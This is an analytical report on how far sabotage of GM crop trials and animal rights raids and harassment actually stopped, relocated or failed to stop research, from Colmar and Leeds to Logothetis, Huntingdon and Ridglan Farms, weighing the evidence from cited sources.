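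*Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (Cell Press, 2013) gives a larger figure, reporting that opponents had destroyed more than 100 field trials in Europe as of 2010. It does not specify which countries this covers, or whether it includes company trials and partly damaged plots, so subtracting Kuntz's figure from it would not give the number of attacks on companies. The number of trials destroyed can also differ from the number of attacks, because one attack can hit several trials and activists hit some trials twice.

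On either count, most trials survived. The EU had received more than 2,000 trial applications by 2010, so 100 destroyed trials would be about one in twenty. The risk was much higher in some places. Farming Monthly, citing the German Plant Breeders Association, reports that opponents destroyed around half of Germany's trials in 2009 and had destroyed six of 16 partway through 2011. In France, raiders disrupted 19 trials in one summer, according to Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage*.

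### What became of the experiments

Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations survived sabotage best. The government commissioned them to find out whether fields of herbicide-tolerant GM crops support less wildlife than conventional fields. *FSTs destroyed*, a document in MayDay Rooms' archive of activist material, lists six damaged sites. Activists destroyed 30% to 70% of the crop at five of them. The sixth lost its whole crop, though possibly because someone had applied herbicide incorrectly. The scientists had spread the study over more than 200 fields, so they could lose a few and still finish. Their results, published from 2003, supported GM opponents on two of the three spring-sown crops. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and less food for wildlife than conventional fields, while GM maize fields had more.

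Sabotage delayed research on genetically modified potatoes at the University of Leeds but did not end it. On 5 June 2008, intruders destroyed a small trial of potatoes that Leeds scientists had engineered to resist nematodes, tiny worms that attack the roots. The scientists lost some 400 plants and abandoned the trial, according to Times Higher Education's *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (2008). *Europe needs to protect its transgenic crop research* (Atkinson and Urwin, 2008) notes that the trial was one of only two the United Kingdom had authorised that year. The Leeds group later completed another field trial, and in 2012 it reported that one of its potatoes resisted the worms outdoors.

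The French public institute INRA consulted far more widely before its trial at Colmar, in Alsace, and still lost it. INRA wanted to test vine rootstocks, the lower part of a grafted vine, that it had engineered to resist fanleaf virus. A first trial in Champagne had ended in 1999 without any sabotage. After a satirical weekly published an article about "GM bubbles in Champagne", INRA's partners feared for the image of their wine and withdrew. Before planting again, INRA set up a local committee that included winegrowers, consumers, environmentalists and a neighbour of the site. Most of the members opposed GM crops, but they helped to redesign the experiment. *Interactive Technology Assessment and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes how the researchers buried a membrane under the plot to keep nematodes in, and removed every flower. Only 70 of the 1,588 vines had GM rootstocks.

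In September 2009 a man acting alone sawed the tops off the vines. The rootstocks survived, so the team grafted new tops onto them. In August 2010, 65 activists pulled the vines up, and the team could not repair them again. Ministers promised to pay for a restart, but France has had no GM field trial of any crop since 2013, according to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024). Before the second attack, the committee had already started a project on how to clear the virus from vineyard soil by leaving it fallow, which moved some of the research at Colmar from a GM method to one without GM plants. Scientists ran more than 60 GM vine trials in the United States, Canada, South Africa, Australia and Chile between 1995 and 2010.

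In 2011, attackers in Germany damaged trials at Gross Lüsewitz and Üplingen that the federal research ministry was funding to develop new ways to assess risk. Feed Strategy's *German wheat, potato field trials destroyed* puts the damage at hundreds of thousands of euros. Kerstin Schmidt, who ran the company biovativ, told Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* that the attackers chose these trials "to weaken research in Germany". The teams had little time to repeat the work in Germany. *The history of GM crops in Italy* (Defez, Errigo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the country has had no applications for new trials since 2013.

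Rothamsted's wheat trial survived a 2012 threat by a group called Take the Flour Back to "decontaminate" the site. The scientists appealed to the public and finished the trial, which showed that the wheat did not work. They worked behind a fence, with security that cost more than the research itself, and only a rich funder could afford that for one experiment.

### Why attack studies of the risks?

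Opponents warned that GM crops could harm wildlife and mix with conventional crops. The Farm Scale Evaluations studied the harm to wildlife, and a government research programme grew maize at Forchheim, in Germany, to study the mixing. Yet GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field* reports that activists trampled part of the Forchheim field in June 2007, a year after a similar attack.

Attackers and other critics questioned the value of the trials. The people who destroyed the maize at Wivenhoe, one of the British farm-scale sites, called the trials "not genuine environmental assessments". They argued that the trials spread engineered genes across the countryside and were meant to wear down public opposition before the crops went on sale. At Colmar, the organic winegrower Jean-Pierre Frick told a French magazine that INRA's research was as much sociological as agronomic, because it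 tested how far a profession would accept something it neither wanted nor needed. Frick considered fanleaf virus a minor problem that lowered yields and improved quality, at a time when Europe was paying growers to uproot surplus vines. After an attack on GM wheat at Pully, in Switzerland, the Green politician Christian van Singer told a newspaper that he did not approve of sabotage, but that the tests did not address the one question that interested the Swiss, which was whether GM organisms were dangerous to health.

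Frick and van Singer were asking for undone science, in this case research on other questions. That is a reasonable demand, but wrecking an experiment does nothing to get the other research done. The worry about spreading genes is somewhat justified for maize and oilseed rape, which can cross with nearby crops, but hardly at all for vines without flowers. And if every outdoor trial is an unacceptable release, scientists can never measure what the crops do outdoors. The results of the British trials counted against two of the industry's own crops, which is evidence against the charge that the trials were not genuine.

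### When the applications fell

The yearly figures come mainly from Lheureux and Menrad, Mitchell's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), and Ichim's *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (2020). These figures count applications, so they don't show how many trials researchers finished.

| Years | New applications in the EU | Attacks on trials | Markets and rules |
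|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | Rise to a peak of 254 in 1998 | Late 1990s: vandals damage trials at Rothamsted | October 1998: last approval before the moratorium |
| 1999–2002 | 61 in 2001, about 33 in 2002 | British farm-scale sites; trials in France and Belgium | 1998–99: British supermarkets start to drop GM ingredients. June 1999: ministers block new approvals |
| 2003–2013 | More than 70 a year on average, with a steep fall from about 2010 | 2008: Leeds. 2009: half of German trials. 2010: Colmar | May 2004: moratorium ends, with stricter rules on safety and labelling |
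| 2014–2018 | About ten a year | Few trials left to attack | 2015: member states may ban GM crops. 2018: a court puts gene-edited plants under GM rules |

In June 1999 environment ministers from several countries declared that they would hold up approvals for the sale of new GM crops until the EU had a stricter law. This moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. It did not apply to field trials, but large companies had submitted 65% of the applications to run them, and they had little reason to test crops they could not sell. Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) reports that about 22% of respondents to a Commission survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM research projects. The researchers concluded that this uncertainty was the main cause of the fall in field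 trials. Since 22% is well short of a majority, other causes, such as shoppers' hostility, must have mattered too.

Sabotage does not explain this first fall well. There were 193 fewer applications in 2001 than in 1998, and activists destroyed only about a hundred trials in all the years up to 2010. To cause such a drop, sabotage would have had to frighten off many researchers whose own trials were never attacked. It surely frightened off some, but applications recovered after their low point in 2002, while activists were still destroying crops in France and Germany.

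The second fall, from about 2010, is harder to judge because it followed some of the worst attacks. Ichim includes vandalism among its causes, along with an EU directive that did little to support trials. Jörg Romeis, of the Swiss research station Agroscope, and colleagues considered vandalism and the cost of security a major factor in the decline in European trials. They were arguing for protected sites, so they had reason to stress the problem. When the German chemical company BASF moved its GM research out of Europe in 2012, it instead cited opposition "from the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The 10 biggest GMO PR disasters of 2012*.

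### Countries with and without sabotage

In the early 2000s, Americans notified their government of 900 to 1,100 GM trials a year. These numbers are not strictly comparable with Europe's, because the United States required a new notification every year while a European one covered 2.6 years on average, but Lheureux and Menrad found no American decline to match Europe's. There was sabotage in the United States too. Biofortified's *GMO crops vandalized in Oregon* (2013) lists a fire at Michigan State University in December 1999 that did $400,000 of damage, and a raid a month later on a government research centre in California that destroyed wheat that was not genetically modified. Attacks then almost stopped for a decade. American researchers therefore had both less sabotage than Europeans and a market for their crops, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

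Regulation ended field research on GM crops in Italy more completely than such research ended in Germany or France during the years when activists were attacking trials. Scientists and companies in Italy ran about 300 trials between 1992 and 2004, then started none for about twenty years. Defez and colleagues blame a 2005 law that made GM planting conditional on official protocols for each species, because the agriculture ministry never approved any. One older trial of cherry, olive and kiwi trees continued until 2012, when its lead scientist, Eddo Rugini, had to destroy the trees.

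Spain had sabotage but kept its research for longer. *GM crop sabotage on the rise* (Ananda, 2010) reports that dozens of people destroyed two GM fields there in July 2010. Yet Spain accounts for 422 of the 940 trial applications that EU countries reported between October 2002 and October 2024. Spanish farmers have been growing GM maize since 1998, so companies had customers. But applications have become rare even in Spain, which suggests that something broader than vandalism caused the second fall. In the Netherlands, however, Defez and colleagues say that fear of protests blocked trials even though the government favoured the technology.

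Sabotage probably explains little of the fall between 1998 and 2002, and a larger but still minor part of the later fall. It mattered most to public scientists in Germany, France and Britain, who had fewer trials to lose and less money for guards. But universities and public institutes had submitted only about 16% of applications in the 1990s. Even if sabotage had stopped all of their applications and none from companies, about 84% would have remained.

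Protest in the wider sense, including lobbying, did much more to stop research than destroying trials did. Lucht (2015), in *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, attributes Europe's strict rules partly to effective lobbying by environmental groups and partly to consumers' perceived scepticism after food scares such as mad cow disease. Lawful campaigners helped to close the market, and companies stopped testing crops they could not sell. The people who destroyed trials may have helped the campaigners by keeping the subject in the news, but nobody has measured that effect.

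Opponents helped to make Europe a minor place for research on GM crops, but they did not stop the research, much of which moved. French scientists and companies took trials to the United Kingdom and Argentina, and Biogemma, a French company whose maize trial had been destroyed by activists, took part in about a hundred trials in the United States. Farmers worldwide planted 206 million hectares of GM crops in 2023.

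### Guards, secrecy and safety research

In 2008 more than 30 masked activists threatened researchers at Agroscope's Reckenholz station in Zurich and destroyed about 30% of the plants in a trial. The Swiss government then set up a permanent trial site there with a fence, an alarm and guards day and night. In 2013 the site's budget was expected to be €600,000 a year. Research groups no longer had to pay for their own security, and Ricroch and colleagues found GM barley, maize and wheat growing at protected Swiss sites in 2022 and 2023. However, a trial in one place tests a crop in only one soil and climate.

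Hiding trials is cheaper, but it conflicts with the public's right to know about them. Activists found French trial sites more easily after the government had to publish a list of about 100 districts with GM trials, according to Farmers Weekly's *Another French GM trial site attacked*. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not keep the locations secret. Secrecy would also have excluded the neighbours and winegrowers who improved the Colmar experiment.

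The EU also funded research on whether GM crops are safe. Reason's *Anti-Biotech Superstition Being Beaten Back In Europe?* quotes the plant scientist Jonathan Jones, who said that the EU had spent €300 million on this research over 25 years and that it had found no evidence of higher risks than from conventional plants. Public concern may have helped to sustain this funding, but sabotage can't have started it, because the programme began in the 1980s, before attacks on European trials became common. In Germany, government money for risk research gave activists more trials to destroy, as the 2011 attacks show.

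### Italy replants

The latest attacks have been on gene-edited plants. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding a gene from another species. Vittoria Brambilla's group at the University of Milan used it to alter three rice genes so that the plants would resist blast, the most serious fungal disease of rice in Italy. The plants did well in growth chambers. Italy relaxed its rules in 2023, and in 2024 the group planted a small plot at Mezzana Bigli, south-west of Milan, but vandals destroyed it.

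Having lost one season to vandals, the group planted three fields in 2025 and harvested all of them. The edited plants looked much like ordinary rice, but blast did not appear that summer, so the group could not test their resistance and lost a second season. In 2026 it planted two larger fields and surrounded them with rice that catches blast easily, to encourage the disease. Brambilla told La Provincia Pavese in December 2026 that results were due by the end of the year (*Riso Tea, in Lomellina la scelta ecologica più forte dei parassiti*).

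Early in 2025, vandals also destroyed a trial of gene-edited grapevines run by researchers at the University of Verona. Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research* condemned both Italian attacks as an attempt to obstruct innovation that could make farming more sustainable. The attacks did not end national government support for gene editing. The agriculture ministry is funding a larger project, in which Brambilla also takes part.

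EU law has since moved in the researchers' favour. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a regulation that divides gene-edited plants into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants with a few changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with more complex changes, and all edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, stay under the GM rules. A statement in *New GMOs* (EUbusiness, 2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that edited farm animals and microbes still have no equivalent route to conventional status.

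The new rules will not apply until 2028, but researchers had already shifted towards the kinds of plants that will be lightly regulated. Every gene-edited crop that Ricroch and colleagues found in EU field trials in 2022 and 2023 would fall into that category. One likely reason is that laboratories avoid plants they expect to have trouble bringing to market.

England has gone further. In 2026 Rothamsted sowed an edited oilseed crop, the first under a British system that requires a notice instead of formal approval. Testbiotech objects in *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) that the public can now find out very little about such trials. This lack of information may make sabotage harder, but it also makes it harder for neighbours to ask questions before planting begins.

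## Which animal experiments did direct action end, move or leave alone?

Opponents of GM crops mostly attacked plants, but opponents of animal experiments have also targeted scientists, which has been more effective at ending particular experiments. Two prominent neuroscientists, one in Los Angeles and one in Tübingen, gave up research on monkeys after long harassment. But one of them now runs a primate centre in Shanghai, and the number of animals that laboratories use has mostly changed for reasons other than direct action.

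### From laboratories to researchers' homes

In 1992 Congress ordered a study of attacks on American businesses and laboratories that use animals. The US Departments of Justice and Agriculture's *AEPA Report to Congress August 1993* (1993) counted 313 incidents between 1977 and June 1993, with a peak in 1987 and 1988. Attackers targeted research facilities or individuals, most of them scientists, in 135 of these. About half of the 313 incidents involved minor vandalism such as graffiti or broken windows. Raiders stole or released animals 77 times and did major damage 26 times. The Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a loose network of secret groups that began in Britain in 1976, claimed responsibility for about 60% of the incidents.

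The count is rough, because it relied mainly on news reports and many victims kept quiet. The two departments also generally could not quantify the effects, so they used individual cases. In one, raiders took the cats from the laboratory of John Orem, a sleep researcher at Texas Tech University. *Federal Report Highlights Animal Rights Terrorism*, from the National Animal Interest Alliance, a group that defends animal-based industries, says that the laboratory effectively closed for 45 days and that the raid cost more than $1 million. That sum included new cats, so the raid delayed the research but did not end it.

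Universities responded to raids with better locks and more guards, which left researchers' homes as the easier target. *Shift in Animal Research-Related Attacks* (Grens) reports on a study of 220 illegal incidents in the United States from 1990 to 2012. The share aimed at universities fell from 61% in the 1990s to 13% after 2000, while the share aimed at individuals' homes or property rose from 9% to 46%.

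Security costs are harder to add up. Hagan's *UK probes costs of extremism* reports that in June 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was asking about 120 universities what they spent on protection, because it feared that the money was coming out of research budgets. Vandals did more than $2 million of damage at the University of Minnesota in 1999. *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* (American Scientist, 2008), written by two researchers who had themselves been targets, quotes Richard Bianco, a vice president at the university, who was more worried about students who saw the attack and decided against a career in science than about the cost.

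### A neuroscientist gives up monkeys

Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used macaque monkeys to study how the brain processes vision. For about two years, activists made insulting phone calls, demonstrated outside his home and visited his neighbours. Strangers approached and frightened his children. Then in June 2006 the ALF tried to firebomb the home of his colleague Lynn Fairbanks, but left the device at her 70-year-old neighbour's house.

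That August, Ringach sent the ALF an email titled "You win". He promised to stop the animal experiments and asked activists to leave his family alone (Erlandson 2006, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*).

Ringach almost certainly stopped because of direct action. He had tenure, a grant and a successful research programme, and no court or regulator had told him to stop. Members of UCLA's neurobiology department wrote in *Discuss, don’t threaten, research* (Daily Bruin, 2006) that he had been "forced to abandon" work that might have led to implants for blind people.

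Other researchers at UCLA continued their work, and activists continued to attack them. They left an incendiary device beside an eye doctor's car in 2007 and set off a firebomb at a psychiatry professor's home in February 2008. The harassment permanently ended Ringach's monkey experiments, but he stayed at the university, and in later years he returned to animal research, using mice, and defended it in public.

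### From Tübingen to Shanghai

Nikos Logothetis ran a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. He was best known for showing what brain scans measure, which he did by scanning monkeys while recording from their neurons.

In 2014 an activist took a job looking after the institute's animals and secretly filmed them for about six months. That September SOKO Tierschutz, a German animal rights group, released an edited selection, which German television broadcast. *Open Letter Regarding the Max Planck Society’s Actions* (Bennett, Jentsch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the activist had more than 100 hours of footage and that viewers saw less than 20 minutes. Some scenes showed a monkey with a rare brain injury after surgery. *Pointless Torture of Experimental Animals by Tübingen Neuroscientists?* (Thier, 2014) reports that Stefan Treue, a primate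 researcher from outside the institute, examined the laboratory and found no sign of systematic rule-breaking.

Threatening emails and abusive messages continued for months. In May 2015 the Max Planck Society (2015), which runs the institute, announced that Logothetis would finish the monkey experiments that already had approval and then work only with rodents. In a letter quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientist abandons research due to protests and lack of support*, he complained of a "never-ending stream of abuse" from activists and the "very slow reactions of scientific organizations".

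The criminal case came almost three years later and was much narrower than the accusations on television. In February 2018 a Tübingen court issued penalty orders, which punish someone without a trial unless they object, against Logothetis and two other employees. Prosecutors thought the researchers should have put down three sick monkeys sooner. Two of the monkeys had recovered with treatment, according to Speaking of Research's *Nikos Logothetis is finally vindicated* (2018). Logothetis appealed, and the Max Planck Society (2018) barred him from animal experiments until the case ended.

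In December 2018 the court dropped the case in return for a payment, without ruling on whether Logothetis had broken the law. This neither vindicated him, as Speaking of Research, which campaigns for animal research, claimed, nor acquitted him, as Protothema's *Greek Director at Max Planck Institute Nikos Logothetis acquitted* reported. The Max Planck Society's *Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019) restored his powers and announced a separate animal unit with a new vet and independent welfare officers, so the affair left the institute with stricter oversight.

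A year later, Logothetis announced a move to China. According to *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026), a notice from CEBSIT, the Chinese institute that hired him, he brought his whole team in 2021 and now leads its International Center for Primate Brain Research.

The Max Planck Society and its critics disagree about who drove Logothetis out. In an open letter, the Max Planck Society (2018) said that he alone had decided to stop primate research, against its advice, and that it had paid for his lawyers and security. It also said that his department had failed to keep responsibility for the animals' welfare separate from responsibility for the experiments. Bennett and colleagues had already argued that the Society was slow to defend him and had not taken the infiltrator to court. The Society says that German law protects people who film undercover in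 the public interest. The FENS-SfN Joint Statement on the Treatment of Professor Nikos Logothetis, issued by two large societies of neuroscientists, accused the Max Planck Society of presuming him guilty.

The Society suspended Logothetis long after he had decided to stop working with monkeys, so the suspension can't explain that decision. Harassment can, and nobody in the dispute denies that it happened. It is less clear whether harassment also led to his move to China. He has since said that it is easier to assemble a multidisciplinary team there than in the West, and a new primate centre would have tempted many people in his field. But he would have had less reason to leave Germany if he had still been running a monkey laboratory there.

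The activists therefore got monkeys out of one German department and delayed its research by several years. They probably didn't reduce the number of monkeys in experiments, since Logothetis now directs a centre for primate research. The Max Planck Society also kept its other primate work. In *This must not set a precedent*, its president, Stratmann (2015), promised not to give in to pressure and reported that more than 4,000 researchers had declared support for Logothetis.

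### Cambridge cancels, Oxford builds

In 1998 Cambridge University proposed a £24 million centre for research on primates. It chose a site on the same road as Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company that was about to become the main target of British animal rights activists. After a public inquiry, the inspector recommended that the government refuse permission. John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, overruled the inspector, citing "national need", the BBC reported.

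Cambridge gave up anyway in January 2004. The estimated cost had risen to £32 million, and the university expected a £19 million deficit over the next two years, according to The Independent's *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*. Security accounted for part of the increase, but people disagreed about how much it mattered. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Cambridge primate testing facility scrapped* (2004), Tony Minson, a pro-vice-chancellor, said the project would have been unviable even without the need for security. Trevor Jones, who spoke for the drug industry, called security the main reason. Neither man was neutral, since Cambridge would not have wanted to hand activists a victory and the industry was pressing for tougher laws against them.

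Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, said in Fazackerley's *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (2004) that the university should never have tried to build there. This seems right, because a quieter site would have needed less protection. The Wellcome Trust, which was paying the original £24 million, had said it would consider a request for more, according to Times Higher Education's *Primate centre's future in doubt*. Without the protests, Cambridge would have had a smaller funding gap and a better chance of filling it. Protest was probably necessary for the cancellation, though it might not have been enough if the university had been richer.

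The cancellation stopped an expansion. Cambridge scientists went on using marmosets, a small kind of monkey, in the laboratories they already had.

Many of the same activists then turned to Oxford, which had started work on a large new building for its laboratory animals, including monkeys. In July 2004 the main contractor pulled out after threats and intimidation. Builders began wearing balaclavas so that protesters could not identify them. The site stood idle for about sixteen months. Work resumed at the end of 2005 with a contractor whose name the university kept secret, and the building opened in 2008.

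Oxford succeeded partly because it had already begun to build and needed the building to replace old animal houses scattered around the university. Attacks were also becoming less frequent by the time work resumed. *UK extremist attacks drop* (Pincock, 2005) reports the drug industry's own count, in which activists damaged company property 29 times in the first half of 2004 but only twice in the first half of 2005. Damage to people's private property fell less, from 56 cases to 35.

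### Huntingdon loses its bank but not its customers

In 1997 a British television documentary showed staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences hitting beagles. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company. They targeted its banks, shareholders, insurers, suppliers and customers. Some campaigners wrote letters and held lawful pickets. Others damaged cars and sent threats to people's homes, and in 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house.

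The campaign against Huntingdon's business partners was effective. The Royal Bank of Scotland ended its loan to Huntingdon, and insurers withdrew. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing on the day its shares were due to start trading. American figures also reflect the change in tactics. Grens reports that business partners and investors were the targets of 17% of incidents after 2000 and none in the 1990s.

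Yet Huntingdon survived. The British government arranged for the Bank of England to give the company an account, and insured it when nobody else would. Huntingdon moved its corporate home to the United States but kept its laboratories in England. In 2015, a year after SHAC disbanded, Huntingdon merged with another firm to form Envigo.

So SHAC changed who financed the tests and probably made them more expensive, but there is little sign that it reduced their number. Regulators required drug companies to test new medicines on animals, so if Huntingdon had gone bankrupt, its customers would have taken their orders to a competitor.

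A large Envigo beagle-breeding facility in Virginia closed in 2022 for a different reason, after federal agents searched it that May. In 2024 Envigo pleaded guilty to animal welfare and pollution crimes and agreed to pay more than $35 million (US Department of Justice, 2024).

### Who closed Ridglan Farms?

After Envigo closed, Ridglan Farms in Blue Mounds, Wisconsin, was the second-largest American breeder of beagles for research. It had been in business since 1966 and also ran its own experiments. By August 2026 it had no dogs left. A prosecutor, several campaign groups, the people who raided it and the charities that bought its dogs can all claim some of the credit.

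Most of the dates below come from ABC7's *Wisconsin beagle research facility that drew protests is closing* (2026) and from a press release by the Center for a Humane Economy, a charity that led the negotiations to buy the dogs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Activists present evidence of cruelty to a judge, because the district attorney has not prosecuted |
| January 2025 | The judge finds probable cause and orders the appointment of a special prosecutor |
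| September 2025 | A state board suspends the licence of Ridglan's lead vet |
| October 2025 | Ridglan agrees to surrender its breeding licence by 1 July 2026, and the prosecutor drops plans to charge it |
| February 2026 | The Center opens private talks about buying dogs |
| March 2026 | Activists break in and take dogs |
| April 2026 | A much larger group storms the site, and police use tear gas. Later that month, two charities agree to buy about 1,500 dogs |
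| June 2026 | One of the charities, Big Dog Ranch Rescue, announces that Ridglan will close for good and hand over its last 475 dogs |
| August 2026 | The last dogs leave |

Ridglan signed the agreement to stop selling dogs five months before the first raid, so the raids can't explain why it stopped, but the threat of prosecution can. Tim Gruenke, the special prosecutor, had enough evidence for one felony charge, over staff who removed swollen glands from dogs' eyes without general anaesthetic or a licensed vet. But Gruenke told PBS Wisconsin that a conviction would only have led to fines, and that Ridglan could have paid them and carried on. So he accepted the company's offer to stop breeding dogs for sale.

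Gruenke would not have had the case without the campaigners. Two animal welfare groups and the activist Wayne Hsiung petitioned the court, and Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, quotes the judge's finding that the district attorney had refused to act. Lawful campaigning therefore deserves much of the credit, but earlier direct action may deserve some too. Three activists had been facing trial for taking dogs from Ridglan, and King (2025), of the group Direct Action Everywhere, wrote to supporters that the case had "completely flipped" into one against the company.

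The October agreement let Ridglan go on selling its roughly 3,000 beagles to laboratories until July, with only the unsold ones going up for adoption, according to FOX6 News' *Wisconsin dog breeder to give up license to avoid criminal charges* (2025). The charities' purchase meant that most went to rescue groups instead, more than 2,100 in all from May onwards, according to Polcyn's *Ridglan Farms beagles* (2026). Talks about the purchase began before the raids, but the charities signed within two weeks of the large April raid. That raid may have made Ridglan keener to sell, but a company with thousands of dogs and about ten weeks left to sell them would have welcomed a bulk buyer anyway. Gruenke said he had always been told that the dogs would be gone by about April or May.

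The raids can most plausibly be credited with ending Ridglan's own research, which the October agreement didn't cover and Gruenke had no power over. After the agreement, Ridglan still had a federal research licence and talked of "entering a new chapter". Eight months later, according to Big Dog Ranch Rescue, it had agreed to stop testing as well. Ridglan's statement that month asked for an end to a "years-long harassment campaign" against its owners, staff and neighbours, which suggests that the pressure had affected them. But a small research business that had just lost its breeding income might have closed without any raids. Ridglan also never confirmed to the IJB that it was shutting down completely (*Controversial breeder Ridglan donates remaining dogs to rescue, reportedly to close doors*).

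The Center for a Humane Economy gives some of the credit to a law it had lobbied for, which ended the requirement to test new drugs on animals. This is less convincing, because Ridglan still had customers in October 2025, and a spokeswoman for a group that supports animal research told the IJB that most of Ridglan's dogs were used in veterinary research.

Even without the 2026 raids, Ridglan would almost certainly have stopped selling dogs by July. More dogs would probably have gone to laboratories first, and the company might have kept a small colony for its own experiments. The raiders faced serious legal consequences. Polcyn reports that 47 people appeared in court in October 2026 over the March break-in.

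The closure of Ridglan's breeding facility probably ended few experiments on dogs. Its former customers can buy from Marshall, the one large American breeder that remains, though perhaps at a higher price. Marshall had about 18,000 dogs at its New York site, according to campaigners quoted in WGLR's *Ridglan Farms will close breeding facility* (2025). But within days of an exposé by the IJB, a Canadian group of investigative journalists, a hospital in London, Ontario, ended a programme of experiments that induced heart attacks in beagles.

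### Did the national totals move?

American laboratories now use about 42,000 dogs a year, according to government figures quoted by the Center for a Humane Economy. The Center also gives a figure of 107,000 primates, but this seems to include monkeys that laboratories kept but didn't use that year. The number used in experiments has been closer to 70,000.

The US Department of Agriculture's annual counts are some evidence that activism reduced the use of animals. The number of dogs used in laboratories fell most steeply just after attacks peaked, from about 180,000 in 1987 to about 110,000 in 1990. However, Congress had tightened the rules on laboratory animals in 1985, and many researchers were switching to rodents, which were cheaper. The number of dogs also kept falling long after that peak, to about 70,000 in 2000.

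Nothing similar followed the next wave of attacks. The Society for Neuroscience's *SfN Charts New Approaches to Combat Attacks by Animal Rights Activists* (2007) says the society heard of six attacks on researchers in 2006, as many as in the five years from 1999 to 2003 combined. Over roughly the same period, the number of dogs used barely changed, and the number of primates used rose from about 58,000 in 2000 to about 70,000 in 2007.

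Britain's Home Office counts procedures rather than animals. The total fell from more than five million a year in the 1970s to about 2.6 million in 2001. The decline coincided with the growth of the animal rights movement, but also with better ways to screen drugs before testing them on animals. The total rose slowly during the most intense years of the campaigns against Huntingdon and Oxford. It passed four million in the 2010s, mainly because scientists were breeding so many genetically modified mice, and has since fallen below three million. Procedures on primates stayed at around 4,000 a year for most of the 2000s.

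German laboratories used about 2,800 primates in 2014, the year of the Tübingen footage, and about 3,500 in 2017. Most were used to test drug safety, so losing even a leading brain research laboratory would barely change the total.

The ALF accused Ringach of killing 30 macaques. Even if that is accurate, the number is also small compared with the roughly 62,000 primates that laboratories in the United States used in the year he stopped.

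## Did direct action bring stricter rules for animal research, or more protection from protesters?

Direct action contributed to both stricter rules and more protection from protesters. It helped bring about national rules in the United States in 1985, mainly because activists gave photographs and videotapes to people who were already lobbying for such rules. A national rule applies to every laboratory in the country, whereas closing one laboratory or breeder spares few animals. Raids and threats also led legislators in the United States and Britain to pass laws that protect research from protesters. The protests that led to the two kinds of law only partly overlapped, although they were part of the same movement.

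### The Silver Spring monkeys

In May 1981 a student, Alex Pacheco, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. Pacheco had co-founded People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) the year before and wanted to see animal research from the inside. The laboratory's head, Edward Taub, was studying whether monkeys could relearn to use an arm after he had cut the nerves that carry sensation from it. Pacheco photographed the 17 monkeys at night and brought in vets and scientists to see them. Several had bitten off fingers they could no longer feel. In September police raided the laboratory and took the monkeys in front of reporters PETA had tipped off.

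Taub said that the laboratory had been clean when he went on holiday, that Pacheco had neglected the cages and that some of the photographs were staged. NIH, which had funded the experiments, found the laboratory grossly unsanitary and suspended its funding. Two NIH officials later reported that monkeys in NIH's own care had undergone the same surgery without developing comparable wounds, so the surgery alone doesn't explain the injuries. Taub was convicted on six counts, but a second trial cleared him of five. In 1983 an appeals court overturned the last conviction because Maryland's cruelty law did not cover federally funded laboratories. The ruling left federal rules as the main protection for animals in such laboratories.

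In October 1981, a month after the raid and before the courts had ruled, Representative George Brown held two days of congressional hearings on the treatment of laboratory animals. In the Animal Welfare Information Center's *Celebrating the 30th anniversary of the Animal Welfare Act*, the proceedings of a 1996 symposium, Brown described the hearings as a result of the complaint to the police and the arrests that followed.

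Pacheco exposed the laboratory by working undercover, without breaking in or destroying anything. His exposé ended Taub's experiments at Silver Spring but not the line of research. When scientists examined the brains of the last surviving monkeys about ten years later, they found that the area for the numbed arm had reorganised far more than most neuroscientists thought an adult brain could. Taub later developed a treatment for stroke patients.

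### The Pennsylvania tapes

In May 1984 the ALF broke into a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania where researchers injured baboons' brains by jerking their heads violently, to study what happens to people in car crashes. The raiders damaged equipment and took about 60 hours of videotape the researchers had recorded. PETA edited the tapes into a film of less than half an hour, *Unnecessary Fuss*, which showed researchers joking about injured baboons and operating on animals that did not seem properly anaesthetised.

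NIH kept funding the laboratory for more than a year. In July 1985, about 100 activists occupied NIH offices for four days. On the last day Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered NIH to suspend the funding, citing NIH's preliminary finding that the laboratory had failed to care for the animals properly. The sit-in probably explains why she acted that week, but without the tapes NIH would have had much less to investigate.

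Two comparisons suggest that the footage mattered more than the break-in itself, although the researchers probably wouldn't have released the tapes themselves. At Silver Spring, photographs led to congressional hearings without any break-in. In April 1985, ALF raiders took several hundred animals from the University of California, Riverside, and did hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage, in a much bigger raid than the one in Pennsylvania. NIH investigated Riverside too, but found no serious fault and did not cut off funding.

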